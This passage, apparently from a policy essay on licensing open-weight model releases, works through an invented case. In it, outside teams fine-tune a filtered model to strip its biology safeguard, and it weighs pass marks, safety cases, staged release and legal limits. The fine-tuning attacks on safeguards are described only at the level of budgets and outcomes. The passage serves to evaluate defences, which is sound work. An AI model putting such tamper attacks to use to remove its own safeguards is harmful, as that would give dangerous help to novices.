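In this illustrative case, all figures about the company and the safeguard are invented. A company wants to publish a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's presumption of systemic risk applies. At the prices used earlier, it cost about $40 million. The company filtered dangerous biology out of the data. It also has an unfiltered model of the same size, which it keeps on its own servers because that model gives novices dangerous help, so the case for releasing the filtered model depends entirely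 on the filter.

The company fine-tuned the filtered model 40 times, each time on 305 million tokens of biology papers, the amount used in the Deep Ignorance attack. Each run costs about $1,200, so all 40 cost about $48,000. The best run recovered a third of the difference between the two models, less than the half that the company had set as the breaking point. No one outside the company has tested the model.

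The regulator sets the budget at $1 million, close to what the EU Code assumes a thief could spend. This would pay for about 830 runs of that size, or a single run on 250 billion tokens. The company's tests amounted to less than 5% of that budget and included no long run. Its claim may therefore be true for the attacks it tried, but the tests don't show whether the safeguards would resist a $1 million attack.

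After reading the company's evidence, the regulator puts the chance that the filter holds against a $1 million attack at 30%. This is a judgment, but a defensible one, since filtering has done better than other safeguards but nobody has tested it with such a budget. The regulator then asks for an outside team with the weights, the unfiltered model for comparison and two months to work. It assumes that such a team would find an existing weakness 80% of the time. If the team fails to break the safeguard, the probability that it is nevertheless weak is

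0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3) ≈ 32%.

Further teams, if they worked independently, would reduce it as follows.

| Outside teams that failed to break the safeguard | Probability that it would still fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 2% |

If the regulator thinks a broken filter would do twice as much harm as release would do good, one team that tries and fails to break it is just enough for approval. If the harm would be 20 times the benefit, approval takes three such teams, or two if the regulator starts from a 60% chance that the filter holds. But teams that have read the same papers will try similar attacks, so a second team's failure is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Choosing teams with different skills would be better than hiring three that work alike.

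The first outside test is worth the delay in either case. Even with the smaller loss, *p* · *d* · *L* is 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 times the model's whole benefit, and a two-month delay can't reduce the benefit by that much.

Now suppose the first team breaks the filter for $60,000 and the regulator refuses publication. The company can still offer the model on its own servers, improve the filter and apply again, or argue that another public model already gives the same help. The last argument would require tests of that other model under the same attack.

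### Five ways to use the evidence

The imagined regulator worked with probabilities, which few officials would do openly. There are simpler ways to turn the same evidence into a decision.

| Approach | What the developer has to show | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | A score above a fixed limit on standard attacks | Quick and equal for everyone | Developers can fit the safeguard to the test |
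| Graded rating | How large an attack the safeguard survived | Keeps information that a pass mark discards | Somebody still has to decide which grade is enough |
| Safety case | A written argument that the release is acceptable, with evidence for each step | Can deal with unusual models and safeguards | A persuasive document can hide a weak test |
| Staged release | Good results at each level of access before the next | Finds some failures while they can still be corrected | The last stage remains irreversible |
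| Worst-case test | Acceptable danger with every safeguard removed | Doesn't depend on the safeguard lasting | Gives no credit for good safeguards |

Regulators could require a minimum score on an existing benchmark, such as TamperBench, to reject weak applications with little effort. Passing should not count as approval, because developers can tune a safeguard to resist publicly known attacks.

Graded ratings resemble the certificates for household safes that Qi and colleagues describe. A model's rating could state how much computing power, what kinds of data and how many attempts failed to break its safeguards. Unlike a safe's rating, it would need a date, because the same attack gets cheaper over time. A grade that is sufficient for a model that knows some chemistry could be inadequate for one that can design viruses, so the rating can inform a release decision but not replace it.

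The safety case comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where an operator has to argue in writing that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The EU Code's reports to the AI Office are a version of it, since they have to explain why the risk is acceptable. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer and colleagues, some at the UK AI Security Institute, work through a case for a hosted assistant. Red teams estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and a model of attackers' behavior is used to convert that effort into an estimate of risk. The case also relies on the developer's ability to respond when users find a new jailbreak. A developer that releases open weights can't rely on this, so its argument has to rest entirely on evidence collected before release.

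The advantage of a safety case over a score is that it makes its assumptions visible. Its main danger is that the applicant writes it and chooses what to include. The regulator, or a team it appoints, should therefore have to write the opposing case, beginning with the attacks the applicant's case omits.

Staged release delays publishing a model's weights, which can't be undone. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers in which the degree of openness depends on risk assessment and demonstrated safety, and finds no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to publish advanced models. The EU Code's examples of safeguards include limiting access to vetted users and withholding the weights at first. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that defenders should get the better model first, because if attackers get the same model on the same day, they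 can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. This works for software flaws that someone can patch, but it helps less with a biological threat, against which a few months of early access may achieve little.

Judging the model at its worst, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is the most reliable method when the result is favorable, because the regulator can then ignore most of the difficulties of tamper resistance. If the result is unfavorable, the method cannot distinguish a fragile safeguard from a good one, and developers would have little reason to invest in better ones.

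Regulators could apply the approaches in order, starting with a worst-case test. Weaker models would pass it and need no evidence of tamper resistance. Models that fail would need a safety case that includes an attack by outside testers, and a graded rating could be part of the evidence. Models with an accepted safety case would still be released to the public in stages. Developers would then do the expensive work only for models that could do serious harm.

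### Would strict proof amount to a ban?

Few people on either side deny that open weights can create risks. According to the blog post *Responsibility follows control*, whose author supports open weights, people disagree more about how serious a risk must be to justify limiting a release, and about whether limits would make the public safer or just give the biggest AI companies more power.

In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick bluntly objects that the company only wants to ban everything that makes these models good. Conditions that nobody can meet would indeed have the same effect as a ban. If "proof" meant a mathematical certificate, no capable open-weight model could pass, because nobody has a useful certificate for a real language model.

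Amodei rejects a ban in his statement and asks for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wants the tests to settle whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows that a model can pass a demanding test without any tamper-resistant safeguard. But Masnick's objection gets stronger as models improve. Once a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, an attack with a $1 million budget may defeat every existing safeguard, and a neutral standard would then stop nearly every open release of such a model.

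Some people would accept that result. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quotes the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that open-sourcing some highly capable models may pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. Those who reject the result must argue either that *L* is smaller than it seems or that something other than a safeguard will limit the harm.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) takes the second course and suggests relying on the firms that provide access to models, which are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. This is somewhat plausible for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. It doesn't cover a group with its own machines, and a company that only rents out chips may not see what its customers run. According to Farahany's summary, the legal scholar Daniel Ho wants developers to report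 actual harms, as drug makers report adverse events, because policymakers lack evidence about theoretical ones. Such reports would help regulators estimate *L* for the next model, but they would come too late to prevent the first disaster, and open-weight developers don't see most of the use of their models.

### Free speech

In the United States, a licensing rule for model weights might violate the First Amendment. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. The main precedent concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in Berkeley, needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption algorithm, and the department refused. As an essay in Lawfare recounts, a district court held that both his paper and his source code were speech, and that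 the export restriction on them was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a ban imposed before publication).

People can read source code, but not the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, but they still consider a restriction on open release an administrative prior restraint. A Lawfare essay goes further, arguing that language models have a clear claim to be treated as pure speech, which would bring the strictest level of review, though it calls the point contestable. Salib replies to such arguments that an AI's output doesn't come from a protected speaker and gets weaker protection, as a tool that people use for speech. Another Lawfare essay, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, takes a similar view of outputs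 but accepts that some laws about AI systems could be unconstitutional.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) concludes that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether the amendment covers weights. Those protections would affect who carries the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to carry that burden and get a prompt court decision. If courts applied that rule to weights, an American regulator would need its own evidence quickly and couldn't wait for the developer to prove its case. This is another reason to have outside teams attack the model early.

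Requiring developers only to publish their test results seems legally safer, but Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that compulsory disclosure can also conflict with free speech. They expect California to be an early test.

### Small developers and foreign models

Harry Godfrey, head of the Little Tech Association, says in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) that a ban would threaten the existence of hundreds of companies that build on open models. A testing rule is milder than a ban, but its costs can still favor large laboratories. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle while noting how well funded the company is.

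Amodei would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from startups and universities. The costs in the imagined application partly support him. The company's 40 attacks cost about 0.1% of what it spent on training, and even the full $1 million budget would be 2.5%. Staff time and delay probably matter more to a small company than computing does. A threshold based on training compute can also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would soon exceed 10²⁵ operations. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or use measures of capability. The Code also allows small and medium-sized companies simpler ways to comply.

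Strict rules in one country may not affect foreign models, and many of the most capable open-weight models come from China. If a Chinese model already offers the same dangerous help, the marginal-risk argument supports approving an American one. The EU can apply its AI Act to foreign developers who offer models on its market, but it can't remove a file from a server in another country. Amodei accepts that testing must be global to work and thinks China might cooperate out of self-interest, at least against biological weapons.

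Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives some reason to hope that China will restrict these models. He writes that the Chinese government could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights, but evidently hasn't yet considered the risk unacceptable. President Xi Jinping has called for both openness and "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster thinks it entirely possible that cyber threats to China's own interests could tip the balance toward control. Until then, regulators elsewhere have to compare the model in each application with the foreign models people can actually download. A foreign model weakens the case for refusal if it is equally dangerous, but not if it is merely popular.
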